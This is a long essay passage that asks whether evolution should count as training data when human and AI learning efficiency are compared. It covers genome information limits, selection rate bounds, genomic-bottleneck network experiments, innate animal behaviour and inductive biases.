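Selection changes the average genotype in a lineage by σ²∇log F each generation. A genotype is treated as a list of numbers, σ² is the variance of genotypes in the lineage, F is fitness, and ∇log F points in the direction in which the logarithm of fitness rises most steeply. The rule for updating a network's weights has the same form, with the learning rate in place of σ². Suppose each extra centimetre of neck raises a giraffe's number of offspring by about 2%, and neck length varies with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, entirely for genetic reasons. The average neck then grows by 25 × 0.02 = 0.5 centimetres a generation. This happens because longer-necked giraffes leave more calves, and it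 doesn't require any giraffe to know the slope.

Grimmer's derivation assumes asexual reproduction and a small spread of genotypes. It also concerns the average direction over many lives, and each life is a very rough test, since an animal with excellent genes can still die in an accident. Selection therefore doesn't calculate a gradient, though a lineage may still follow one. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) leaves open, among other questions, how selection divides credit among many genes.

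### Most of what each generation learns dies with it

Premise 2 is true, but it's easy to exaggerate. Cats have kittens, as Mitchell and Cheney observe, but a cat doesn't pass its form on to them. Every kitten begins as a single cell and builds a body and brain from scratch. Mitchell and Cheney compare the genome to the compressed code in the middle of an autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. In this analogy, evolution compresses and the growing embryo reconstructs. Any evolutionary prior, meaning an inductive bias produced by selection on an organism's ancestors, must come through the genome, whether it takes the form of wiring, learning rules or rewards.

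Some researchers train neural networks with genetic algorithms, which copy the weights of the best performers into the next generation and add random noise. Midler and Vazquez (2026) contrast this with treating evolution as setting the initial condition from which a network learns. The second approach is much closer to the human case, because no child inherits the finished connections of a parent's brain.

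In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) describes how the members of an ordinary animal species learn throughout their lives, but everything they learned is lost when they die. Only a slight change in how common various genes are carries over to the next generation. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a twenty-year generation, in the time evolution takes a single step.

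People lose less of what they learn at death than other animals do, because they pass some of it on through culture. Pope estimates that even if only one part in ten thousand survives this way, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. The inputs are guesses, and the estimate assumes that one brain update is worth at least one step of evolution. Pope was arguing against the idea that AI will improve in a sudden leap because human abilities did, but the loss of learning at death is also an objection to one tempting way of adding up evolution's data.

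Grimmer, for example, imagines an unbroken chain of parents and children who take in 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years. The total is 730 billion words, more than the roughly 300 billion tokens that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. But GPT-3's tokens all changed one set of weights, whereas the words in Grimmer's chain changed thousands of separate brains, and those changes died with their owners. The words could influence descendants' genes only by affecting who survived and had children.

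This effect can still favour good learners, a result biologists call the Baldwin effect. In Grimmer's model, young birds have to learn to spot predators that may differ from those their parents faced, and each failure carries a small risk of death. If the risk is 1%, a bird that makes five mistakes while learning has a 95% chance of surviving them, and one that makes twenty has an 82% chance. Genes for fast learning become more common, but what the birds learned about particular predators is lost, so their childhoods affect the lineage almost entirely through selection for learning ability.

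Meta-learning trains a system on many tasks so that it learns new ones faster. Researchers call the slow training across tasks the outer loop and the faster learning within each task the inner loop. Premise 2 is defensible if it refers to results of the outer loop, but false if it means that a baby inherits what its ancestors learned in their own inner loops.

### What the species knew before the individual

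The claim that inborn expectations are the learning of our ancestors is older than genetics. Kant had argued that space, time and causality are a priori, meaning that the mind brings them to experience rather than getting them from it. In the nineteenth century Herbert Spencer proposed that they are a priori only for the individual, because the experience of earlier generations had built them into the nervous system. Spencer believed that parents pass on habits they acquire during life, so on his theory children inherit their ancestors' lessons, which Pope denies.

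Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, argued in a 1941 essay on Kant that natural selection suits our ways of perceiving to the world before we have perceived any of it, just as it suits a fish's fins to the water before the fish hatches. The psychologist Donald Campbell gave this approach its usual name, evolutionary epistemology, in 1974. He saw natural selection, individual learning and science as versions of one process, in which variations arise blindly and the successful ones survive.

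Grimmer quotes a similar claim from 1988 by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world". Grimmer also quotes Noam Chomsky, who found a precursor in Plato's theory that we remember some of our knowledge from an earlier existence. Chomsky attributes this knowledge to the genes rather than to memory.

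The standard objection is that selection favors useful beliefs, and useful beliefs needn't be true. Suppose a mouse loses one unit of fitness whenever it bolts for no reason, and a hundred units whenever it fails to bolt from a cat. It should then bolt whenever the chance of a cat is above 1 in 101. Selection could therefore produce a mouse that treats every rustle as a cat and is wrong 98 times out of 100. A defender can reply that the mouse still tracks something real, since bolting at random wouldn't improve its fitness. But that secures accuracy only where mistakes reduced our ancestors' fitness, and mistakes about atoms did not.

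This is a bigger problem for the claim that evolution gave us knowledge than for the claim that it trained us. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee truth either, only high scores, but it still counts as training. An inherited bias improves data efficiency only if it suits the task, and a bias that helps mice avoid cats may not help with learning grammar.

### Four cases for the third premise

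One way to judge premise 3 is to try it on cases where the history is clear.

Suppose a company copies a trained model's weights to a new data centre. The new machines have never processed any training text, but calling the copy untrained would be absurd. Premise 3 correctly implies that the copy is trained, because it keeps everything that pretraining put into the weights. The case is relevant to what it took to produce a starting state, which for a copy of DeepSeek's larger model is 33 trillion tokens.

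Suppose a company fine-tunes a pretrained model on 1,000 legal contracts and advertises an AI that needed only 1,000 examples. This is the useful number for a customer who already has the pretrained model, since it describes how well the model learns from that starting state, but it's badly misleading as a description of what the product took to make. Defenders of the evolutionary objection think the figure of 200 million words is misleading in the same way. It would be if somebody presented it as everything that went into producing an adult, but not if the question is how much language a newborn needs.

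A foal can walk within hours of birth. The better explanation is that it had little left to learn, like the learner that inherited nineteen of its twenty digits, rather than that it learned spectacularly well from its data since birth. Evolution is obviously part of that explanation, but we can say that selection shaped the foal's nervous system without saying that the foal spent millions of years in training. People normally say that foals walk without training, and they don't mean to deny evolution.

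The last case adapts a 1987 thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, assembles an exact physical replica of him. Davidson argued that this Swampman wouldn't mean anything by its words, because it had no history connecting them to things. If the lightning instead produced a replica of a newborn baby, the replica and the original would learn to talk equally fast in the same conditions, whether or not Davidson was right about meaning. The reason is the same as for a network with typed-in weights, which would learn as fast as a pretrained one. Yet Premise 3 implies that the original baby has had an immense amount of training and the replica has had none.

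Calling the ancestry "training" makes no difference to how well either baby learns, which seriously limits the evolutionary objection. History still matters for explaining why a baby starts out able to learn. The replica's good start is a fluke we should never expect to see. Somebody who guesses fifteen binary digits at random gets them all right once in 32,768 attempts on average, and a working baby's brain is a far less likely accident. Selection explains why billions of these brains exist, whether or not we call it training.

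Premise 3 is also too broad. A physics student keeps results that took Newton and others whole lifetimes to find, but nobody counts those lifetimes as part of the student's training. Similarly, a language model keeps some of what people have learned and written down, and people could learn it partly because of how they evolved. If indirect results count, human evolution is also part of the model's training, and a fair comparison between people and models would have to include it for both.

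Someone who counts evolution as training could include only the processes that set a learner's starting state, and leave out whatever reaches the learner as data because we have already counted it. This rule excludes Newton's work and keeps evolution. But it also includes the decades of human research behind a network's architecture and optimiser, which nobody counts in the 33 trillion tokens.

### What makes it the same learner

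Premise 3 relies on retained information to connect an earlier process with a later learner. One could instead require that the two processes adjust the same parameters, pursue the same objective, or happen to the same individual. The criteria give different answers:

| Criterion | Pretraining, for a copied model | Pretraining, for a fine-tuned model | Childhood, for a learner driver | Evolution, for a newborn |
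|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same parameters | Yes, as numbers | Usually | Largely | No |
| Same objective | Yes, if training continues as before | Sometimes | Unclear | No |
| Retained information | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Same individual | Debatable | Yes | Yes | No |

Evolution fails the same-parameters test because selection changes how common genes are, while childhood learning adjusts brain connections that don't exist until an embryo grows them. The test is too strict, although it fits the usual idea of training, in which data change a system's adjustable parts. In one common kind of fine-tuning, engineers freeze all the pretrained weights and train a small set of new ones. The test would exclude pretraining here, even though it is clearly part of that model's training.

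Requiring every stage of training to share the same objective also excludes evolution. Pope describes the brain as learning from rewards and from errors in predicting what it senses, neither of which measures reproductive success. People who use contraception show how far the brain's objectives can diverge from reproductive success. However, this criterion would also separate a model's pretraining, which rewards prediction, from its later reinforcement learning, which rewards high scores, even though both adjust the same weights.

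The same-individual criterion is closest to ordinary speech. It also agrees with Pope, who regards ancient and modern people as separate training runs of the same system. But it has trouble with copies. If a company makes 1,000 copies of a pretrained model and fine-tunes each for a different customer, there are 1,000 learners by any ordinary count, and each was shaped by the whole of pretraining.

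Measuring training by retained information handles copies and frozen weights best, which gives defenders of the evolutionary objection some reason to prefer it. But it doesn't justify comparing the ancestors' total experience with a child's 200 million words. That total belongs in a measure of everything the evolutionary search used, including what ancestors learned but didn't pass on and all the lineages that died out. Evolution can reduce the data a child needs only through the information carried forward in the genes.

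## How much learning the genome can carry

Genes can pass on only a limited amount of information, because an egg cell holds only so much DNA. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel bases his case against counting evolution as pretraining on this limit. He puts the human genome at 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading AI model take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely found good hyperparameters and loss functions rather than weights. Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training, such as the learning rate, and a loss function is the formula that turns a network's output into an error.

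Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes is too high. DNA has four letters, so each position takes two bits to record. Khan and Venkatesan, in *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence*, put the genome at about 3.2 billion pairs of letters, which makes 6.4 billion bits, or 0.8 gigabytes. Patel's figure is consistent with counting one byte (eight bits) per letter, as a text file would. Everyone has two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but they are so alike that the second adds little information. The correction helps Patel's case, because at one byte per weight, DeepSeek's larger model would fill 1.6 terabytes, or 2,000 times the genome's capacity.

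The brain is larger still, with about 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, according to Khan and Venkatesan. The genome therefore has less than one ten-thousandth of a bit for each synapse. A full list of connections would need far more, because identifying the neuron at the other end of each synapse, out of 10 billion, takes about 33 bits. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that the wiring of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, would take at least 10^15 bits. That is five or six orders of magnitude more than the genome can hold, a mismatch they call the genomic bottleneck.

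The capacity argument rules out nothing for the worm *C. elegans*, because its genome has room to specify every connection between its neurons. The worm has 302 neurons, and Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that a table of every possible connection between them would take about 90,000 bits, or a few times that if it included the strengths. The worm's DNA can hold about 200 million bits.

### The part that selection has shaped

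The genome could hold 0.8 gigabytes, but it probably holds much less. A position that can change freely without affecting the organism carries no information about what helped its ancestors. *Information Theory of Genomes* therefore suggests judging the content of DNA by how well evolution has conserved each position. Comparisons between mammals usually suggest that selection has conserved 5% to 15% of the human genome. At 10%, the conserved part could hold at most 640 million bits, or 80 megabytes. A much larger part of the genome takes part in some biochemical process, but *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) points out that this doesn't mean selection has strongly shaped it.

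Counting only the 1–2% of the genome that Patel says codes for proteins would leave 8 to 16 megabytes. That is too strict, because much of the rest of the DNA controls when and where each gene is active. Mitchell and Cheney think these control sequences matter at least as much as the proteins for the form of the body.

Counting conserved positions can also miss information that selection has spread thinly across many sites. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population in which 1,000 genetic sites each had a slight effect on one trait. Selection added about 88 bits of information in total, but only about 0.088 bits per site, too little for any single site to look conserved.

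Nobody knows precisely how much of the genome's information is specific to the brain. About four fifths of our roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes are active somewhere in the brain, but most of them are also active in other organs, and a gene that helps every cell burn sugar carries little information about how to learn a language. If 80 megabytes is about right for the whole body, the part specific to the brain must be smaller.

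### How fast selection can fill the space

Selection also needs time to put information into the genome. The replicator equation gives a simple version of the limit. Each generation, a variant's share of the population grows by the factor f/f̄, its own fitness divided by the average. If the variant starts with a share p and ends up in everyone, all these factors multiplied together must equal 1/p. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum over the generations:

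log₂(f₁/f̄₁) + log₂(f₂/f̄₂) + … = log₂(1/p)

The right-hand side is the information gained. This measure goes back to *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (Kimura, 1961), which defined genetic information as minus the logarithm of the probability that something would arise by chance. For a variant that starts in one of 1,024 individuals, this is ten bits. If carriers never leave more than twice the average number of offspring, each term on the left is at most log₂ 2 = 1. Selection therefore gains at most one bit per generation, and the variant needs at least ten generations to take over.

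A variant with a smaller advantage takes longer to spread through a population, but the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane found that the total number of deaths needed is the same however strong selection is. According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), Kimura later noticed that this number is exactly the information gained.

The derivation assumes a population so large that chance plays no part, only one variant spreading at a time, and a maximum relative fitness of two. Kimura used a lower cost of selection that he thought realistic and got a rate equivalent to about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that our lineage might have gained about 10^8 bits (12.5 megabytes) since the start of the Cambrian period, some 500 million years ago. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) criticises the measure because it allows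 the spread of a single variant to create more than one bit. If a gene has only two versions, knowing which one replaced the other provides a single bit, however rare that version was at first.

Sex may raise the limit greatly. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* credits the physicist David MacKay with showing that selection acquires information faster when parents' genes recombine. In MacKay's model, an organism's fitness depends on how many of its G genetic sites are in the better of two states. If each site is as likely to be good as bad, the number of good sites has a standard deviation of √G/2 across individuals. If only the fitter half breeds, the average rises by about 0.8 of a standard deviation, and recombination then restores much of the variation for the next round. With 100 million sites, the average could rise by about 4,000 good sites in a single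 generation.

The physicist Robert Worden claimed in 1995 that the limit is about one bit per generation, whether or not a species reproduces sexually. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript* (2022), he calls MacKay's assumption that the benefits of genes simply add up "absurd", though he agrees that both results depend on the choice of model.

Hledík and colleagues proved a more general limit. They compare a population under selection with the same population evolving by mutation and luck alone. The information is a measure of how differently the two are likely to turn out, so if selection fixes n letters of DNA exactly, it has stored 2n bits. The limit is

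information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

Here N is the size of the population, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. C, the cost of selection, measures how much fitness varies between individuals. The proof covers several standard models of reproduction and allows for interactions between genes, but it gives only an upper bound. Much of the selection in a real population removes harmful mutations, which preserves existing information without adding any.

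The older limits were stricter because they ignored chance. If selection is so harsh that only the carriers of one new variant can breed, the variant takes over in a single generation, and selection gains just one bit per unit of C. Under weak selection, the population mostly drifts at random, and a slight bias is enough to change where it ends up. Selection can then gain up to N bits per unit of C. For example, in a sexual population of 10,000 where relative fitness has a standard deviation of 10%, C is about 0.007 and the ceiling is about 144 bits per generation.

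These rates imply very different limits on how much genetic information could lie behind whatever is special about human learning. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees perhaps 240,000 generations ago. Since then, selection could have added about 9 kilobytes at Kimura's rate, or over 4 megabytes at 144 bits per generation. One language-learning prior that researchers distilled into a neural network came from a source of only 21 kilobytes, which exceeds the first limit but fits easily within the second. Until biologists agree on which limit applies, the speed of selection is a weaker objection than the size of the genome.

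### Growing a large network from a small one

A short rule can specify a very large structure. Shuvaev and colleagues give the example "connect to your four nearest neighbors", which wires up a grid of any size. But a network wired as a simple grid can't direct the spinning of a web or recognise a face, and Anthony Zador, a co-author, had argued earlier that animals are born with many such abilities. The researchers therefore looked for compact rules that would produce a network that could already do a task.

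Each neuron in a large network had a label, which in the first experiment was a string of ten binary digits. A second, much smaller network, whose weights acted as the genome, took the labels of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair filled in the large network's weights. This loosely resembles how cells in an embryo might connect according to the molecules on their surfaces.

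Training alternated between the two networks. The researchers first trained the large one briefly on the task, starting from random weights. They then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, and used its imperfect copy as the large network's starting point in the next round. For photographs, which used a deeper network, they phased the copy in gradually. After 500 rounds, they tested the large network exactly as the genome had built it, on images that neither network had been trained on. The table gives results for handwritten digits and for small colour photographs of things such as cats and aeroplanes. Both tasks have ten categories, so guessing scores 10%.

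| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Correct before further training | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Photographs | 1,369,738 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

A genome of 1,973 numbers was enough to build a network that read digits almost as well as a fully trained one. When the researchers shuffled the weights this genome produced, accuracy fell back to 10%, so the arrangement of the weights mattered. But the shuffled network learned much faster than one with ordinary random weights. Inheriting a suitable spread of large and small weights was therefore useful even without their arrangement, and that spread takes very little information to describe.

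On the photographs, the genome gave the network only a head start. When the researchers aligned the learning curves at the same level of performance, networks with and without a genome improved at the same rate. One would expect this pattern if a network inherited some of the answers but used the same learning rule.

Inheritance helped on some new tasks and not on others. With the digit genome, the network learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than it would have from random weights. The photograph genome did much better when the new task was reading house numbers in street photographs. Copying all the weights of a network trained on the first photographs cut training from about 20 passes through the house-number data to one, and the genome did just as well with 92 times fewer numbers. When the network inherited only its first layer, it reached 50% correct after 3.2 passes with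 the genome, compared with 4.8 with direct copying. Inheriting only the last two layers slowed learning.

Shuvaev and colleagues suggest that digits are too simple to force a network to learn general features of images, whereas photographs are complex enough. That's plausible, but the network used for photographs was also deeper, and its architecture already suited images, so the complexity of the task may not be the only reason for the difference.

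The method also worked when the networks learned from rewards. A network with 3.3 million weights played the video game BeamRider at nearly its trained level from the first game, even after compression of about 3,500-fold. A simulated running animal with a much smaller network of 6,092 weights moved nearly as well as a trained one from the start after 4.9-fold compression, and stronger compression lowered its early scores only modestly. The animal ran normally with a genome, but without one it often learned to move by tumbling on its head or sliding on its back. After the researchers raised gravity by 50%, the animal with the genome did badly at first but recovered much faster than one that had inherited all the old weights, because it had no odd habits to unlearn.

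For the digits, finding a genome whose network needed hardly any training took about four times as much training as learning the task once. The search used 500 rounds of 10,000 images, or 5 million presentations, while ordinary training from random weights took about 20 passes through 60,000 images, or 1.2 million. This is no reason to doubt the newborn network's 94%, but the search would not be worthwhile for anyone who needed only one network.

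The experiment shows that compact genomes exist for these tasks, but not that natural selection could find them. In each round, the genome absorbed what the large network had just learned, much as Spencer thought children inherit their parents' habits. The researchers admit that this is biologically unrealistic, though they expect the net effect to resemble that of selection. They also used gradients, which natural selection does not use.

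The human bottleneck is also much narrower. If each number in the BeamRider genome takes 32 bits, even the 3,500-fold compression leaves about 0.009 bits per weight, around 140 times what our genome has per synapse. Shuvaev and colleagues expect larger networks to compress further, because the labels need only one extra digit each time the number of neurons doubles. This label length sets a lower limit on the genome's size, but a genome that small might not build anything useful.

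Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, applied the idea to short-term memory. A reservoir is a network whose internal connections stay fixed, so only its output connections need training. Theirs received a stream of ones and zeros and had to output, for instance, whether the last n digits contained an odd or even number of ones. They built it from identical modules of 20 to 80 neurons, adding one module for each additional digit to remember, and used a small genome network to generate the connections from each module to the next. Without the genome network, remembering 40 digits with 80-neuron modules would mean training about 243,000 of these connections directly. The size of the genome hardly changed as the number of digits increased.

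The genome also generated very repetitive connections. Those leading into different modules had average correlations of 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 when the researchers trained the connections directly. Networks with small modules also withstood random changes to their connections better if a genome had generated them. This is good evidence that a small genome can wire up a working memory, at least where the same operation can be repeated at every step. It isn't evidence of faster learning, because Hamidi and colleagues define learning efficiency as the hardest task solved divided by the number of trainable parameters, which leaves out the amount of data, and some of their genomes took longer to get started than direct training did.

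A real genome can rely on much more than these artificial ones. In Mitchell and Cheney's account, the embryo builds the machinery that reads its DNA as it grows. Proteins made from some genes switch on others, which produces new types of cell, and those cells read different parts of the same DNA. Physics makes proteins fold, so the genome doesn't need separate instructions for folding, just as a cake recipe doesn't have to explain the chemistry of baking. The egg also supplies proteins and chemical marks on its DNA, but the mother's genome directs most of this, so it may not add much to what the lineage has learned.

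The amount of structure that 0.8 gigabytes can specify therefore depends on what reads it, just as the length of a computer program depends on the language. Mitchell and Cheney list how much self-organising physics contributes as an open question.

### Why bits don't measure the data they save

The capacity argument shows that evolution can't have chosen our brain's connections one by one with no pattern linking them. A genome of 6.4 billion bits can take at most 2^(6.4 billion) forms, while a wiring list of 10^15 bits can take 2^(10^15), so the genome can specify only a tiny fraction of possible brains. Mitchell and Cheney note that animals with identical genes develop differently even in nearly identical conditions, which suggests that the genome leaves many details open.

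Patel's conclusion also requires that nothing like pretrained weights could fit into a genome, even in compressed form. But 1.6 billion weights at four bits each take up 0.8 gigabytes, and developers have released language models of about that size that write fluent English. Fitting one into 80 megabytes would be much harder, especially since the same DNA also has to specify the rest of the body. We know that newborns have no such model from observing them, not from the size of the genome.

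Even if we had a firm figure for the inherited bits, we wouldn't know how much data they save. In the example with twenty binary digits, each inherited bit saved one observation, but only because each bit was one of the answers and each observation revealed one answer. The learner that gave each observation a quarter of its proper weight needed 80 observations where a Bayesian needed 20. If a single genetic switch decided between these two learning rules, one inherited bit would save 60 observations on each similar problem. A rule that makes a network look for the same features everywhere in an image is nearly as short, and with it the network doesn't have to learn to detect edges separately in each part of the image.

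Other bits, such as those that specify liver enzymes, may keep a child alive without reducing the number of sentences the child has to hear to learn a language. The same information can even help with one task and hinder another. The 1,973 numbers that nearly eliminated training on digits slightly slowed training on clothes.

For an ideal learner, however, the number of bits in a genome does limit the benefit of inheriting it. An ideal learner could inherit nothing and instead run every learner that a genome of b bits could specify, giving them equal weight at first and updating the weights by Bayes's rule. It would assign any data at least 2^−b times the probability that the best of those learners assigns. Its total error, in bits, could therefore exceed the best learner's by at most b, however long it ran. For the human genome, b is 6.4 billion. If the ideal learner did worse by one bit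 per word, it would reach this limit after 6.4 billion words, a small fraction of DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens.

No computer could run 2^(6.4 billion) learners, however. A real network follows one training procedure, and if that procedure is poor, more data may never make up for it. The value of an inherited bit depends on how hard it would be for the learner to discover the same thing itself. Hyperparameters and loss functions take few bits to write down, but they affect everything a brain learns. So even if Patel is right that evolution supplied little else, evolution could still have saved us an enormous amount of data.

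## What is inherited: wiring, learning rules and rewards

Genes might supply four things. The first is specific wiring, meaning connections that already do something useful, like the weights of a trained network. The second is architecture, the larger layout of the brain, including which areas it has and which of them receive signals from the eyes or ears. The third is a learning rule, which determines how experience changes the connections, as the optimiser does in a neural network. The fourth is a reward function, which determines which outcomes count as good for the learner, like the loss function or score that engineers choose. Patel thinks that evolution mostly found hyperparameters and loss functions, but a spider hunts without being taught, so it must inherit more than those.

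All four can make one learner do better than another on the same data, so they are inductive biases in the broad sense. In some cases they are also biases in the narrow sense, which means preferences among hypotheses that fit the data equally well.

### Behaviour that needs little learning

The case for inherited wiring rests largely on animals that can do things almost as soon as they are born. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from a clever learning algorithm. A child would have to ask a question every few seconds for a year to collect as many labelled examples as the more than ten million used to train one system for answering questions about pictures. Unlabelled experience is much more plentiful, but many animals don't have time to learn from that either. Squirrels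 jump from tree to tree within months of birth, and newly hatched spiders are ready to hunt.

Zador's best example, burrowing in deer mice, controls for upbringing. Closely related species dig burrows that differ in length and complexity, and pups raised by a mother of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig.

This rules out copying the foster mother, but not learning. The pups might inherit circuits for the digging itself, or they might inherit only a preference for a certain kind of tunnel and learn to dig it by practice. Byrnes, in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised in 2026), gives an imaginary example of the second kind. A bird is born able to judge what a good song sounds like but not knowing how to sing one, and it learns by trial and error. Most people would call that bird's song innate, even though it had to learn to produce every note.

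The evidence for wiring is more direct when researchers know the circuit. Mice react defensively to a dark shape that grows quickly overhead, as a diving hawk would. According to Byrnes, a circuit in the mouse's brainstem (which joins the brain to the spinal cord) detects approaching birds and connects directly to another circuit for running away. This is a bias in the narrow sense, because the mouse treats the shape as dangerous before it has any evidence. Similarly, the networks that Shuvaev and colleagues built from a small genome could read most digits before any further training.

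Zador also explains that animals have to learn some things because genes can't record facts that change within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it would still have to find out where the local fruit grows. Inborn ability is still an advantage when learning would only lead to the same adult level. Suppose one species performs at 98% of that level from birth, while another starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. The first should outcompete the second, because more of its young survive the month.

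Zador accepts that people are an outlier and spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. The clearest cases of inherited wiring are therefore very different from a child learning a language, the case that matters most for the data gap. For people, he proposes that innate circuits provide a scaffold and experience fills it in. When rat pups first explore outside the nest, cells in their brains already form a map of the space, although the contents of the map depend on where they go. Zador suggests by analogy that the brain's language areas might be a scaffold for grammar and vocabulary, but the rat findings are not evidence for this.

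It is hard to prove that a scaffold is inherited, even for recognising faces, which is simpler than grammar. Zador cites monkeys that preferred faces the first time they saw any. But in 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys they had raised without seeing faces did not develop the patches of cortex that normally respond to faces, and looked more at hands than at faces. An inherited preference might still exist in some older part of the brain, but the specialised cortex seems to need experience to develop.

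If most of what an animal can do is innate, evolution's share of the relevant data is very large. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" might be just as accurate, or inaccurate, a name as "supervised learning" for training on labelled examples, because a network's training has to accomplish what evolution and learning within a lifetime together do for an animal. This is the most sympathetic form of the objection from evolution, and it is much more convincing for a spider than for a child, unless human language also depends on a lot of inherited wiring.

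### Ferrets that see with their auditory cortex

Experiments on ferrets suggest that the function of much of the cortex isn't fixed in advance. In the late 1980s, Mriganka Sur and colleagues began redirecting the optic nerve in newborn ferrets, whose visual pathways are still immature. On one side of the brain, they removed the places where fibres from the eyes normally end. They also cut off the ears' input to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound signals to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, so the auditory cortex received signals from the eyes instead of the ears.

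When these ferrets grew up, cells in their auditory cortex responded to light. Many responded most strongly to lines at a particular angle, as cells in the visual cortex do. Neighbouring cells responded most strongly to similar angles, forming a map that was less orderly than the one in a normal visual cortex.

In 2000, Sur's group tested whether the animals could use this cortex to see. The researchers trained ferrets to go to one spout for a sound and another for a light, showing the light only on the side handled by the normal half of the brain. Then they flashed a light where only the rewired half could process it. The ferrets mostly went to the spout for light, though their vision on that side was blurrier than normal.

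The results suggest that the auditory cortex has a learning rule general enough for vision, and that its usual input makes it auditory. A single neural network design can likewise learn to process text, images or sound, depending on the training data. But the ferrets also inherited normal eyes, which sort visual signals before the brain receives them, and the imperfect map suggests that the auditory cortex isn't quite interchangeable with the visual cortex. We can also learn little about language from the experiments, because ferrets don't learn it.

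Rewiring experiments show why architecture deserves its own category. Sending the eyes' signals to a different brain area greatly changed what that area became, though nobody specified its connections one by one. This routing is a bias in the broad sense because it determines which data an area receives. Architecture can also be a bias in the narrow sense. A network built to look for the same features everywhere in an image tends to respond to a cat in the left corner as it would to one in the right, but nobody would call an engineer's choice of such a network pretraining.

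### Does the cortex learn from scratch?

Byrnes goes much further than the ferret experiments, proposing that more than 90% of the human brain by volume "learns from scratch". This part includes the whole cortex and the striatum, a deeper structure involved in choosing actions, which together make up about 80% of the brain. It also includes the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which adds about 10%. The rest includes the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region that regulates hunger and other drives.

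Byrnes says that a part of the brain "learns from scratch" if its initial output helps the animal no more often than chance would, and it becomes useful only by learning during the animal's life. A network with random weights and an empty flash drive both meet this definition.

Byrnes says the cortex learns from scratch, meaning only that it starts without connections that already produce useful behaviour. He does not claim that it starts as a blank slate. It can inherit a learning rule, an architecture, and settings, some of which change with age, such as different learning rates in different areas. It could even have 50,000 different learning rules in 50,000 places and still meet his definition, although he thinks the rules are broadly similar throughout.

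Byrnes therefore objects to the phrase "evolutionary pretraining". A pretrained network can do useful things as soon as it is switched on, and he thinks a newborn's cortex cannot. He also criticises Zador for treating the brain as a single system when asking how much of it is innate. The mouse that flees from a hawk fits Byrnes's theory because the circuit that makes it flee is in the brainstem. His main disagreement with Zador is about whether the cortex also contains ready-made circuits, for instance for faces or grammar.

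Evidence from newborns gives Byrnes some support. He cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. But experiments on babies are hard to interpret. Newborns stick out their tongues after seeing an adult do it, which textbooks have presented as established imitation, though flashing lights and bursts of music have the same effect. By three months, a baby has been awake for about four million seconds, so even a real ability at that age may have been learned.

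Byrnes also argues from parts of the brain whose fine wiring appears to be random. The adult cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, which mix incoming signals in many combinations. Byrnes doubts that a genome of less than a gigabyte could specify what each of them connects to, and similar cells in genetically identical fruit flies do have different connections. If the mixing is random, the meaning of each output signal isn't fixed in advance, so the cells that receive it have to learn it. This argument works well for the cerebellum but is weaker for the cortex, because random mixing occurs in only some cortical areas and a brain could mix signals randomly in one place while inheriting useful circuits in another.

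Byrnes says he is confident mainly because he has assumed for years that the cortex learns from scratch, and has kept finding satisfying explanations of other facts about the brain. That's a reasonable way to choose a working theory, but it's hard for anyone else to check. He also says he isn't sure how many neuroscientists agree with him.

If he is right, a child starts learning language with a cortex closer to a network with random weights than to a pretrained one. The child might still need far less data because of a better learning rule, a more suitable architecture or more helpful rewards.

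### Learning rules can have preferences

A learning rule can affect how much a learner learns from each example, as in the earlier case where one learner gave each observation its proper weight and another gave it a quarter of that weight. An inherited learning rate would be a bias in this broad sense, and so would a sensitive period in childhood when some connections change more easily.

But some learning rules also favour particular explanations. In a 1966 experiment, the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water while a light flashed and a clicker sounded at every lick. They made some of the rats ill and gave others electric shocks. Afterwards, the rats that had been ill avoided the flavour but not the light and noise, while the rats that had been shocked did the reverse.

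Both groups had experienced the flavour together with the light and noise, so their data didn't show which had caused the sickness or pain. The rats behaved as if food causes sickness, and sights and sounds go with pain. That is generally a good guess for an animal that eats whatever it finds. This is inductive bias in the narrow sense. The rat only has to be born with a rule that connects some kinds of events more readily than others, not with a dislike of any particular flavour.

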